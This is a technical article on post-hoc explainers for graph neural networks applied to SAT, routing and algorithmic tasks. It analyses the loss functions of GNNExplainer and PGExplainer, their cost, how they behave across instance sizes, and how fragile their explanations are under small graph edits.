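# Explaining graph neural networks on combinatorial and algorithmic tasks with mask-learning and Shapley subgraph explainers

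## How graph neural networks handle combinatorial problems, and what an explainer returns

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. The network stores a vector of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it by combining messages from the node's neighbours. Molecules and social networks are typical inputs. Researchers have also trained GNNs on combinatorial problems, which involve picking a solution from a finite but very large set of candidates. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists the imitation of classical algorithms, the travelling salesman problem and logical satisfiability among the uses. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) adds facility location, network design and scheduling.

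A trained GNN returns an answer without reasons. An explainer takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and returns the parts of the input that supposedly produced the prediction. Well-known examples are GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. There is little work applying explainers to combinatorial problems, and it is recent. In *ARM-Explainer*, Sharman and Hassini (2025) wrote that they knew of no earlier work that systematically explained GNN predictions on such problems. *RouteExplainer* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2024) explains delivery routes, but it accepts a route from any solver and uses nothing from inside the network that may have produced it.

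### Message passing

One round of the update has three steps, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, write as MSG, AGG and UPDATE. For each neighbour of a node, the network computes a message from the vectors at both ends of the edge. It combines the messages with an aggregator, which is usually a sum, mean, minimum or maximum. Then it computes the node's new vector from the old vector and the combined message:

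$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\big\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_v^{(t-1)}, h_u^{(t-1)}, e_{uv}) : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector at node $v$ after round $t$, $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ is whatever data the edge carries, such as a distance. MSG and UPDATE contain the weights that training adjusts. In their survey of the field, Cappart, Chételat and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*, give a common concrete version:

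$$h_v^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(h_v^{(t-1)} W_1 + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)} W_2\Big)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Take three nodes in a row, A–B–C, with a single number at each: 1 at A, 2 at B, 4 at C. Let $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = 0.5$. All the numbers are positive, so $\sigma$ changes nothing. After one round:

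- A has $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$
- B has $2 + 0.5 \times (1 + 4) = 4.5$
- C has $4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$

A second round gives A the value $2 + 0.5 \times 4.5 = 4.25$, of which 1 comes from C's starting value through B. After $L$ rounds, a node's vector depends only on nodes up to $L$ edges away, so an explainer for a single node's prediction needs to search only that neighbourhood.

The choice of aggregator affects which neighbors influence a node. In the first round, a mean would give B $2 + 0.5 \times 2.5 = 3.25$, and a maximum would give it $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$. Under the maximum, A could start at any value up to 4 without changing B's result, so the edge A–B has no effect on B in that round. None of these aggregators depends on the order of the messages, so renumbering the nodes leaves the answer unchanged. Combinatorial problems require this because, for example, reordering a formula's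 clauses doesn't change its meaning.

### Formulas, routes and algorithm inputs as graphs

A Boolean formula in conjunctive normal form is a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause is a list of literals (variables or their negations) and holds when at least one of them is true. The satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. The literal-clause graph has one node per literal, one node per clause, and an edge between each literal and every clause that contains it. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) illustrates NeuroSAT, one of the earliest GNNs for SAT, with the formula $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\neg x_1 \lor x_2)$. The formula's graph has four literal nodes and two clause nodes. The first clause is connected to $x_1$ and $x_2$, the second is connected to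 $\neg x_1$ and $x_2$, and $\neg x_2$ is not connected to any clause.

A GNN does not use node names, and Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* that the graph therefore loses information unless extra edges join each literal to its negation. For example, over two variables, $x_1 \land \neg x_1$ is a contradiction and $x_1 \land x_2$ is satisfiable, but without the extra edges both formulas give the same graph, with two literal nodes each connected to its own one-literal clause and two literal nodes with no edges. NeuroSAT includes the negation edges as a separate type. In each round, it first updates the clauses from their literals, then updates the literals from their clauses and their own negations, using sums to aggregate the messages.

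Some networks use a smaller variable-clause graph, with one node per variable and edges labelled $+1$ for a plain occurrence or $-1$ for a negated one. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) reports that this graph needs less memory and time for the networks it covers. The choice of graph also affects what an explainer can identify, since a variable node represents both literals.

Routing problems are represented as complete graphs, in which every pair of nodes is joined by an edge, because a vehicle could drive from any place to any other. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest closed tour through a set of places, and vehicle routing adds conditions such as vehicle capacities and time windows. The graph has a node for each customer and one for the depot, with coordinates as node features. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*,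 process such graphs with attention layers, a form of message passing in which the network computes a weight for each message. Since every possible edge is present, all the information lies in the positions and distances. With 100 places the graph has 4,950 edges, of which a tour uses 100.

For a graph algorithm the input is a graph already, and the encoding has only to add the algorithm's starting state. Bellman-Ford finds the shortest distance from one source node to every other node. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, mark the source with 0 and every other node with infinity (in practice, the longest shortest path in the graph plus one), store the edge lengths as edge features, and train a GNN to reproduce each step of the algorithm:

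$$x_v^{(t+1)} = \min\Big(x_v^{(t)},\ \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(x_u^{(t)} + e_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

This is the message-passing formula with addition as the message and minimum as the aggregator. Suppose the three-node graph also has an edge A–C, the source is A, and the lengths are 0.3 for A–B, 0.4 for B–C and 0.9 for A–C. After one round, B's distance is 0.3 and C's is 0.9. In the next round, C's distance drops to 0.7 because the path through B has length $0.3 + 0.4$, and its predecessor, the node before it on the shortest path, changes from A to B. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) shows that a network with a maximum aggregator can do the same by flipping the sign of the messages before and after aggregation.

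Veličković and colleagues trained otherwise similar networks with different aggregators on 20-node graphs and measured how often each network predicted the correct predecessor at the algorithm's last step.

| Aggregator | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 96.84% | 93.88% | 88.79% |
| Mean | 93.20% | 58.02% | 43.93% |
| Sum | 80.49% | 52.06% | 37.32% |

The mean network performs nearly as well as the maximum network on 20-node graphs but falls behind on larger ones, so it probably did not learn the shortest-path rule.

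Neural solvers for SAT and routing cannot yet replace classical solvers. Peltonen and Wattenhofer describe end-to-end neural SAT solvers as mostly of methodological interest and impractical on large instances, while classical solvers handle millions of variables. GNNs are also used within classical solvers, where their guesses guide the search.

### What comes out of the network

NeuroSAT returns one class for the whole graph. After the last round, it turns each literal's vector into a score and uses the average score to classify the graph as "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". A network that imitates breadth-first search, the standard algorithm for finding which nodes a source can reach, instead labels each node as reachable or not.

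Other networks return a number at each node, such as a Bellman-Ford distance. *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (2025) describes a GNN that gives each variable in a formula two numbers, from which a SAT solver gets a weight and a preferred truth value for that variable. Sharman and Hassini study a network for the maximum clique problem, the search for the largest set of nodes that all share edges with one another. The network gives each node a probability of belonging to such a set. A fixed rule then builds the clique by starting from the most probable node and going down the list, adding each node that has an edge to all the nodes chosen so far. It repeats this from other starting points and keeps the largest result. Explaining one node's probability therefore doesn't fully explain the clique, which also depends on the other nodes' probabilities and the fixed rule.

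Routing networks often build a solution as a sequence of choices. Kool and colleagues write the probability of a tour $\pi$ on an instance $s$ as a product over its steps:

$$p(\pi \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(\pi_t \mid s, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_{t-1})$$

At each step, the network chooses the next place from those the tour has not yet visited. Each step is a classification over these places, so the classes change as the tour grows. Each choice also constrains all the later ones.

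Most explainers are designed for models that predict one class per graph or one label per node. Ying and colleagues formulate GNNExplainer for node classification "without loss of generality" and extend it to whole graphs and predicted edges. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which presents another explainer, uses the same phrase for classification tasks. Classes are convenient because a classifier assigns each one a probability, so an explainer can look for a small subgraph that keeps the predicted class probable, and anyone can then check whether the class stayed the same. If the model instead predicts a distance, and 0.7 becomes 0.72 on the subgraph, someone has to choose a tolerance to decide whether the prediction was preserved.

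When a model predicts a number, one part of the graph may push the prediction up while another pushes it down. *MEGAN* (2022) objects that existing post-hoc methods return a single explanation that cannot separate the two effects. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark of explainers across several tasks, reports that regression datasets, which have a number as the target, are scarce, and it had to adapt one and generate another. The benchmark excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX because both failed its entry criteria. Handling regression was one criterion, but others concerned node and edge features, the form of the output and the software licence, so the exclusion is only weak evidence about whether the two methods can handle regression.

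Researchers who test algorithmic networks have partly avoided the difficulty. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) leaves out tasks with numerical answers because scoring them is ambiguous. It keeps shortest paths by asking for each node's predecessor, which turns the output into a classification whose classes are the nodes of the graph. Standard explainers can then be applied to Bellman-Ford. This does not help with tours, where the assumption of "without loss of generality" seems doubtful.

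### What an explainer returns

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX are post-hoc methods, which explain a trained network without changing its weights. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu et al., 2023) contrasts them with self-interpretable networks, which select a subgraph as part of their own computation and predict from that subgraph alone. An explainer returns a set of nodes and edges called the explanation subgraph. Explainers limit its size because otherwise the whole input graph would always qualify as an explanation.

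A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, too many to try them all. Some explainers therefore learn an edge mask, a weight between 0 and 1 on each edge that scales the message passing along it, and then discard the edges with low weights. GNNExplainer adjusts its mask to keep the prediction probable and the mask small. Suppose that in the row A–B–C, B receives the message 1 from A and 4 from C, and the mask is 1 on A–B and 0.1 on B–C. With a sum aggregator, the mask reduces the total at B from $1 + 4 = 5$ to $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$, so C has less influence. With a minimum aggregator, the same mask gives C more influence. It lowers C's message from 4 to 0.4, which is now below A's message of 1 and so determines the result at B.

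An explanation subgraph is sufficient if the network makes the same prediction from that subgraph alone. It is necessary if removing it from the input changes the prediction. Kakkad and colleagues draw a similar distinction between factual explainers, which search for the parts of the input with the most influence on the prediction, and counterfactual explainers, which search for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction.

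Part of an input can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a network judges satisfiability without error and receives a formula with the four one-literal clauses $x_1$, $\neg x_1$, $x_2$ and $\neg x_2$. The clauses $x_1$ and $\neg x_1$ are sufficient for the prediction "unsatisfiable" because they contradict each other (such a subset is called an unsatisfiable core). They are not necessary, because $x_2$ and $\neg x_2$ still contradict each other after their removal. If the formula contains only $x_1$ and $\neg x_1$, the clause $x_1$ is necessary, because the formula becomes satisfiable without it, but it is not sufficient, because it is satisfiable on its own.

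### Three questions about the same prediction

That example assumed a flawless network, which makes it easy to confuse three questions that have different answers: which parts of the input matter for the task, which parts affect the network's output, and what computation the network performs on those parts.

A classical solver can find the clauses that make a formula unsatisfiable, so the network isn't needed for that. The network may also have reached the right label without relying on those clauses. Selsam and colleagues warn that it is easy to construct collections of SAT problems in which crude statistics predict satisfiability perfectly. If the unsatisfiable formulas in a training set had more clauses, a network could classify them all correctly by counting clauses, and the contradictory clauses would matter no more to its prediction than any others. To block such shortcuts, they generated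 formulas in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differ in the sign of a single literal occurrence out of about a thousand. Their network, NeuroSAT, classified 85% of the test formulas correctly.

Peltonen and Wattenhofer give two formulas that some graph neural networks provably cannot tell apart, although only one is satisfiable. The first, which is satisfiable, requires $x_1 = x_3$, $x_1 \neq x_2$ and $x_2 \neq x_3$. The second replaces the last condition with $x_2 = x_3$, which makes it contradictory. Each condition takes two clauses of two literals, and in both formulas every literal occurs in exactly two clauses. If all literal nodes start with the same vector and all clause nodes do too, as in NeuroSAT, then all literals receive the same messages in every round, and so do all clauses. The network must therefore give both formulas the same answer. If it answers "unsatisfiable",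 it is right about the second formula, but the contradiction cannot be the reason. An explainer that returned the contradictory clauses would correctly show why the formula is unsatisfiable but misrepresent how the network reached its answer. Kakkad and colleagues caution more generally that post-hoc methods may extract features with only a spurious correlation to the task.

An explainer can correctly identify the parts of a graph that a network uses without showing what the network computes from them. *Mind The Gap* (2025) writes Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search directly into the weights of a GNN. Both programs pick a minimum over a node's neighbours, but Bellman-Ford compares accumulated distances and breadth-first search compares node numbers. The two could draw on the same edges around a node, and an explanation subgraph would then look the same for both. Telling them apart requires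 examining the vectors and weights inside the network, or looking for a circuit, a small set of internal connections that carries out a given computation. Selsam and colleagues examined NeuroSAT's internal vectors, which a subgraph of the formula does not show, and found that the literals' vectors split into two clusters when the network switches to a confident "satisfiable". Reading the clusters as true and false yields a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable test formulas.

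What an explanation should cover depends on who is asking for it. A developer who puts a GNN inside a SAT solver wants to know what the network relies on, because a shortcut that worked on the training formulas may fail on a customer's. A dispatcher is often asking about the task. Kikuta and colleagues give the example of someone who must justify why an emergency power-supply vehicle went to one location and not another. Their method solves the rest of the route again with the other location forced in, which explains the route equally well whether or not a neural network produced it. Researchers in algorithmic reasoning want to know what computation the network performs. In their paper presenting the CLRS benchmark, Veličković and colleagues propose testing models on larger instances and corner cases to find out how far they have "truly learned" an algorithm and how far they have fitted the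 statistics of their training data.

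## Explainers that learn a mask over edges: GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both use gradient descent to learn an edge mask that preserves the prediction while most of its weights stay low, so they aim for sufficiency. GNNExplainer learns a new mask for each prediction, while PGExplainer trains a small second network that computes the weights for any input.

### From mutual information to a loss function

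Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$ that has the most mutual information with the network's prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ \mathrm{MI}(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when every class is equally probable. $H(Y)$ depends only on the trained network and the full input, and neither changes during the search. Maximising the mutual information therefore comes down to minimising the other term, the uncertainty that remains when the network receives only $G_S$:

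$$H(Y \mid G_S) = -\sum_c P(c \mid G_S)\,\log P(c \mid G_S)$$

A limit on the size of $G_S$ keeps the explanation small.

Taken literally, this formula rewards a subgraph for making the network confident in any class. Suppose a network gives "satisfiable" a probability of 0.9 on a full formula, 0.95 on one subgraph and 0.01 on another. The entropies are about 0.20 and 0.06, so the formula favours the second subgraph, even though the network predicts "unsatisfiable" on it. Ying and colleagues actually optimise a version that replaces the entropy with the cross-entropy for the predicted class $\hat y$, which is $-\log P(\hat y \mid G_S)$. This loss is 0.05 for the first subgraph and 4.61 for the second, so it favours the first. They say this version addresses "why does the trained model predict a certain class label" rather than the model's confidence. Replacing $\hat y$ with a different class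 makes the same loss find edges that favour that class.

### From subgraphs to a mask

To avoid trying all $2^m$ subsets of a graph's $m$ edges, Ying and colleagues treat the subgraph as random. Each edge is present independently with its own probability $\omega_{ij}$, and the aim is to minimise the average loss over the random subgraphs. This step alone still allows the best subgraph, because probabilities of 0 and 1 pick out a single subgraph, but it makes alternatives hard to represent. If either edges $a$ and $b$ or edges $c$ and $d$ are enough to preserve a prediction, giving all four edges a probability of one half keeps at least one complete pair only 7 times in 16.

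Averaging over random subgraphs would still take many runs of the network. GNNExplainer instead runs the network once on the average graph, in which each edge's probability scales the messages along it. If $\ell$ is the loss, this replaces $\mathbb{E}[\ell(G_S)]$ with $\ell(\mathbb{E}[G_S])$.

This replacement is the weakest step in the derivation. Ying and colleagues justify it with Jensen's inequality and call the new objective an upper bound on the old one. But when $\ell$ is convex, Jensen's inequality makes the new objective a lower bound, so making it small does not guarantee that the average loss is small. Convexity also does not hold for neural networks, as they concede. The step therefore rests on their observation that it often leads to good explanations in practice.

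For example, suppose a node adds up three messages, 1, 1 and −1, and the network gives the predicted class its highest probability when the total is 1, as it is on the full graph. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) also produce a total of 1, so they minimize the loss on the average graph. But in the random subgraphs that these weights describe, the total is 1 only half the time, and otherwise it is 0 or 2.

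The last step writes each weight as $\omega_{ij} = \sigma(M_{ij})$, where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can then adjust the numbers $M_{ij}$ freely. Most implementations add two penalties, and He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write the whole loss in a form equivalent to this:

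$$\min_M\ -\log P\big(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big) + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} + \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_{(i,j)} h(\omega_{ij})$$

$$h(\omega) = -\omega \log \omega - (1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)$$

$A$ is the table of which nodes share an edge, $\odot$ multiplies it entry by entry with the mask, and $|E|$ is the number of edges. The $\alpha$ term penalises size, and the $\beta$ term penalises weights near 0.5, which pushes them towards 0 or 1.

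In the example, the size penalty is the same for the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0), since both sum to 1, and both also give a total of 1. The entropy penalty favours (1, 0, 0), which describes an actual subgraph and so has zero entropy. Without this penalty, the explainer could return (0.5, 0.5, 0), which no cut-off turns into a good explanation. A cut-off below 0.5 keeps both edges and gives a total of 2, and a cut-off above 0.5 keeps neither.

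The weights start at random values that average 0.5. At each step, GNNExplainer runs the network on the masked graph, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. He et al. show that the entropy penalty has no average effect at the start, because its slope at 0.5 is zero. After that, it speeds up each weight's movement in the direction of its first step, provided the rest of the loss keeps pushing the same way. Because the loss is not convex, the weights settle in a local minimum, which can differ between random starts.

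For a prediction about a single node, the explanation tends to be connected. An edge with no path to the node cannot affect the prediction, so only the size penalty acts on its mask value, pushing it down. Ying and colleagues point out that the explanation of a whole-graph prediction can have several disconnected pieces. They suggest keeping the largest piece when the explanation ought to be connected, as in chemistry.

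GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features, replacing the masked features with values drawn from the data. This mask selects the same features for every node in the explanation. In a routing problem whose node features are two coordinates, it could rank the horizontal coordinate above the vertical one but could not identify a particular customer whose position mattered. PGExplainer does not explain node features.

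### Turning weights into a subgraph

Gradient descent gives every edge a weight, but someone must still decide how many edges to keep. In their experiments, Ying and colleagues set the explanation size to the size of the planted motif on synthetic graphs and to 10 on real ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that studies measuring accuracy usually use the size of the known answer, but they object that most real datasets have no known answer. Using a fixed percentage has a different drawback, because removing half the edges may not affect the prediction at a node with a large neighbourhood but may overturn it at a node with a small one.

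Choosing the cut-off is harder for combinatorial problems because the right explanation size varies between instances. A minimal unsatisfiable core may contain two clauses or several hundred. If the smallest core takes 40 edges and the cut-off keeps 10, the explanation cannot contain a whole core, however well the mask ranks the edges.

The cut-off also creates a graph that the network may never have run on during optimisation. Raising one weight from 0.7 to 1 and lowering another from 0.3 to 0 changes the messages, which can change the predicted class. A low final loss therefore shows only that the soft mask preserves the prediction, so the thresholded subgraph needs to be checked separately.

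### When the mask reduces to a sign rule

For simple networks, He and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's long optimisation gives nearly the same answer as a short calculation. Take a network with one round of message passing that adds up the weighted messages $\omega_i m_i$ and converts the total into the probability $p$ of the predicted class with a sigmoid. Leaving out the entropy penalty, the slope of the loss with respect to one weight is

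$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial \omega_i} = -(1-p)\,m_i + \alpha$$

With messages 1, 1 and −1 and all weights at 0.5, the total is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.62. If $\alpha$ is 0.005, the slopes are about −0.37, −0.37 and 0.38, so gradient descent raises the first two weights and lowers the third. The slopes keep the same signs throughout, and the weights end near (1, 1, 0). Because GNNExplainer has removed the message that counted against the prediction, the network gives the predicted class a probability of 0.88 on the explanation, compared with 0.73 on the full graph.

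He and colleagues prove two propositions about this behaviour. The first covers networks with a single linear layer, a sum aggregator and two classes. In these networks, the subgraph with the highest mutual information contains exactly the edges whose messages raise the score of the predicted class. The second allows more layers but applies to one edge at a time. The best weight for an edge is 1 if the score keeps rising as the weight goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if the score keeps falling.

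These results suggest a rule that they call Positive Gradients. It computes the slope of the network's output with respect to each edge on the unmasked graph and keeps the edges with a positive slope. This takes one backward pass through the network, compared with 100 steps of gradient descent for GNNExplainer in one of their experiments.

The first test used graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network learned to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks and the sign rule had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means two masks are proportional. GNNExplainer gave low weights both to grey neighbours, which were irrelevant, and to neighbours of the losing colour, which counted against the prediction. Running it again with the other class as the target recovered the evidence against the original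 prediction.

The second test is closer to a graph algorithm. A four-layer network predicted the length of the shortest directed path from any of 50 infected nodes to a given node in a random graph of 1,000 nodes. It made no errors on the test graph, and the cosine similarity between the GNNExplainer mask and the sign rule was 0.85. Masks without negative entries tend to have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. A mask of random numbers between 0 and 1 has an expected similarity of about 0.61 with a rule that keeps half the edges, and about 0.87 with a rule that keeps all of them. So 0.85 indicates strong agreement only if the sign rule discards many of the edges.

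The infection task also shows a limitation of giving each edge a single weight. GNNExplainer applies the same weight in every round of message passing, so its mask cannot show that an edge's message was decisive only in the third round, for example. He et al. also scored edges separately for each round and searched for the highest-scoring path. For nodes with a single shortest infection path, this search found the correct path 99.07% of the time, compared with 91.12% for an earlier approximate method.

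He and colleagues tested how often the condition of their second proposition holds by varying edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recording changes of sign, using three common architectures with one to five layers. Only a small percentage of edges changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in whole-graph classification. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the sign rule in whole-graph classification. He and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the penalties that push weights towards 0 and 1. A satisfiability verdict is a whole-graph classification, so for SAT the sign rule is only an approximation that needs testing. The theory also assumes a sum aggregator, so it does not cover a minimum, under which a lower weight can give a message more influence.

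The peaked network from the earlier example shows why considering one edge at a time may not be enough. If neither of the other edges is present, raising the weight of a message of 1 brings the total closer to 1 and helps the prediction. If the other message of 1 is already present, raising the weight takes the total past 1 and hurts the prediction. The sign of an edge's effect therefore depends on the rest of the mask. He et al. acknowledge that their analysis may miss such dependencies. They are common in combinatorial problems, where a clause that is harmless alone can complete a contradiction when combined with others.

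### PGExplainer's shared edge network

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for each prediction, without using earlier ones. Ying and colleagues proposed combining explanations afterwards by aligning about ten from the same class with a reference explanation and taking a kind of median. They note that the alignment is closely related to finding the largest common subgraph, a hard combinatorial problem. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which learns from many predictions at once.

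PGExplainer first runs the trained GNN on the full input and takes each node's vector after the last round, $z_i$. For every edge it joins the vectors of the two end nodes and feeds them to a small neural network, which returns a score. When the task is to explain a prediction at one node $v$, the input also includes $z_v$, because an edge may matter for one node's prediction and not for another's:

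$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i;\, z_j;\, z_v])$$

The same multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, scores every edge in every graph. The sigmoid of an edge's score is the probability $\theta_{ij}$ that the edge belongs to the explanation.

During training, PGExplainer draws random graphs from these probabilities. An ordinary draw makes an edge either present or absent, and that jump has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Luo and colleagues therefore use the binary concrete distribution, which replaces the jump with a smooth function of the score:

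$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + s_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

The randomness comes from $\epsilon$, a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the sampled weight $\hat e_{ij}$ comes to 0 or 1. For an edge with a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, three draws of $\epsilon$ give these weights:

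| Temperature | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ | $\epsilon = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the edge is practically absent or present, while at 5 it is about half present regardless of the random draw. Luo and colleagues lower the temperature from 5 to 2 during training. They report that relatively high temperatures work well and that low ones can hinder the optimisation. PGExplainer therefore trains mostly on random graphs with partial edges. Unlike GNNExplainer, it does not replace the average loss with the loss on the average graph, but its soft masks still differ from real subgraphs.

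The GNN then runs on each sampled graph, and PGExplainer compares the output with the output on the full graph. With $K$ samples for each instance $i$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c} P\big(c \mid G^{(i)}\big)\,\log P\big(c \mid \hat G^{(i,k)}\big)$$

plus penalties for size and entropy. Gradient descent adjusts only the weights of the MLP.

GNNExplainer's loss keeps falling as the probability of the predicted class approaches 1, whereas PGExplainer's is lowest when the class probabilities match those on the full graph. If the network gave "satisfiable" a probability of 0.6, an explanation that raised it to 0.99 would do well under GNNExplainer's loss and badly under PGExplainer's. PGExplainer should therefore be less prone to discarding evidence against the predicted class, at least when the original prediction is uncertain. He et al. leave explainers of this type to future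 work, so their propositions neither confirm this nor rule it out.

Luo and colleagues also describe two optional penalties. One applies only when the sum of the edge weights exceeds a chosen budget, and the other encourages edges that share a node to have similar weights, which favours connected explanations. They used neither in their main comparison with GNNExplainer, where PGExplainer had higher accuracy on planted motifs, by up to 24.7% in relative terms. PGExplainer also did well without any penalties on all but one of the synthetic datasets.

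### Cost, and instances of different sizes

GNNExplainer learns one number per edge and processes every edge at each step of gradient descent, so the computation for one explanation grows with the number of steps times the number of edges. A trained PGExplainer runs the GNN once, then evaluates the MLP once for each edge. In the configuration that Luo and colleagues used for node classification, the MLP has roughly 4,000 weights regardless of input size, while GNNExplainer's mask for a routing problem with 100 places has at least 4,950.

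Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. That figure leaves out the time to train PGExplainer but includes GNNExplainer's optimisation, so it compares the time each method takes for an additional explanation. Whether PGExplainer saves time overall depends on how many explanations someone needs. Luo and colleagues train for 30 passes over the training instances. With 30 instances and one sample per instance, that is 900 training steps, as many as GNNExplainer would use for nine explanations at 100 steps each. PGExplainer would therefore save a developer a lot of time on thousands of formulas but none on a single formula.

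"Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network" leaves out the training time, arguing that a few training instances are enough. Its experiment used 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 30 training instances. With more of them, accuracy on new instances rose and varied less between runs, but it was already fairly good with a handful. However, the instances in each synthetic dataset contain copies of the same few motifs, such as a five-node house or a six-node cycle, so the edge network had to learn to recognise a pattern that always looks alike. None of the paper's experiments trains on small graphs and tests on much larger ones, a situation that developers of combinatorial networks routinely face.

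Sharing works across sizes only if the node vectors in a large instance resemble those in the training instances, which is doubtful with a sum aggregator. In the simple update rule with $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = 0.5$, if a node and its four neighbours all start at 1, the node reaches 3 after one round. With 40 neighbours it reaches 21, a value the edge network may never have received in training. A mean aggregator gives 1.5 in both cases. In a routing problem, every place is a neighbour of every other, so the number of neighbours grows with the instance.

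The vectors at the two ends of an edge must also contain enough information to judge the edge. In the two formulas of Peltonen and Wattenhofer that some GNNs cannot tell apart, all literal nodes have the same vector and so do all clause nodes, so PGExplainer must give every literal-clause edge the same score. GNNExplainer has a separate number for each edge, and its random start could lead it to prefer some edges, but that preference would not reflect any difference in how the network treats them.

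A third difficulty, for both explainers, is that the size penalty gives every edge the same weight $\alpha$ in small and large graphs, while the effect of a single edge on the prediction often shrinks as the graph grows. NeuroSAT averages its scores over all literals, so a change that affects a few literals moves the average about a tenth as much in a formula ten times as large. A penalty that removes only irrelevant edges from small formulas could therefore remove relevant ones from large formulas.

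Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on size in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, where they ran PGExplainer on synthetic graphs with known explanations. They measured accuracy as the number of edges in both the explanation and the known answer, divided by the number in at least one of them. When they doubled the number of building blocks, from about 520 nodes to about 1,020, accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.43. When they made the smaller graphs denser, from an average of 2.7 neighbours to 3.9, it fell to 0.31. They stopped there because they expected accuracy below 0.3 for most explainers. Part of the drop may come from the cut-off, which kept the top quarter of the edges. If the known answer has 6 edges out of 24, a perfect ranking scores 1. If it has 6 out of 48, the explanation contains 12 edges and the score cannot exceed 0.5.

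### Small changes to the graph, large changes to the explanation

If two nearly identical graphs get the same prediction for the same reason, their explanations should be nearly identical. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for graph edits that break this expectation in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*. Their attacker may add or delete two edges. The edits must leave the prediction correct, keep the degree distribution almost unchanged, and spare the edges of the original explanation, since deleting those would change it trivially. The attacker knows the explainer's loss function and original explanation but not its mask weights.

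Finding the best edits is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. The more successful of their two approximate attacks simulates how the explainer would learn its mask and picks the edits that most reduce the mask's weights on the original explanation's edges. They compared it with random edits. The table gives the average share of edges in the original explanation that were missing from the new one, for MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, and OGBN-Products, a large network of products.

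| Explainer | Dataset | Two random edits | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Molecules | 34.6% | 64.8% |
| PGExplainer | Molecules | 44.7% | 64.8% |
| GNNExplainer | Products | 21.1% | 42.2% |
| PGExplainer | Products | 7.7% | 36.1% |

The random edits are at least as informative as the attack, because they replaced more than a third of the explanation on molecules without being chosen to do harm. The molecules average about 30 atoms, so changing two edges is a substantial edit. Part of GNNExplainer's figure may also come from its random starting weights, since neither of the study's two baselines tests for this by rerunning the explainer on the unedited graph. An attacker who did not know the loss function and used a generic one replaced 42.5% of GNNExplainer's explanation on molecules and 49.0% of PGExplainer's, only a little more than random edits did.

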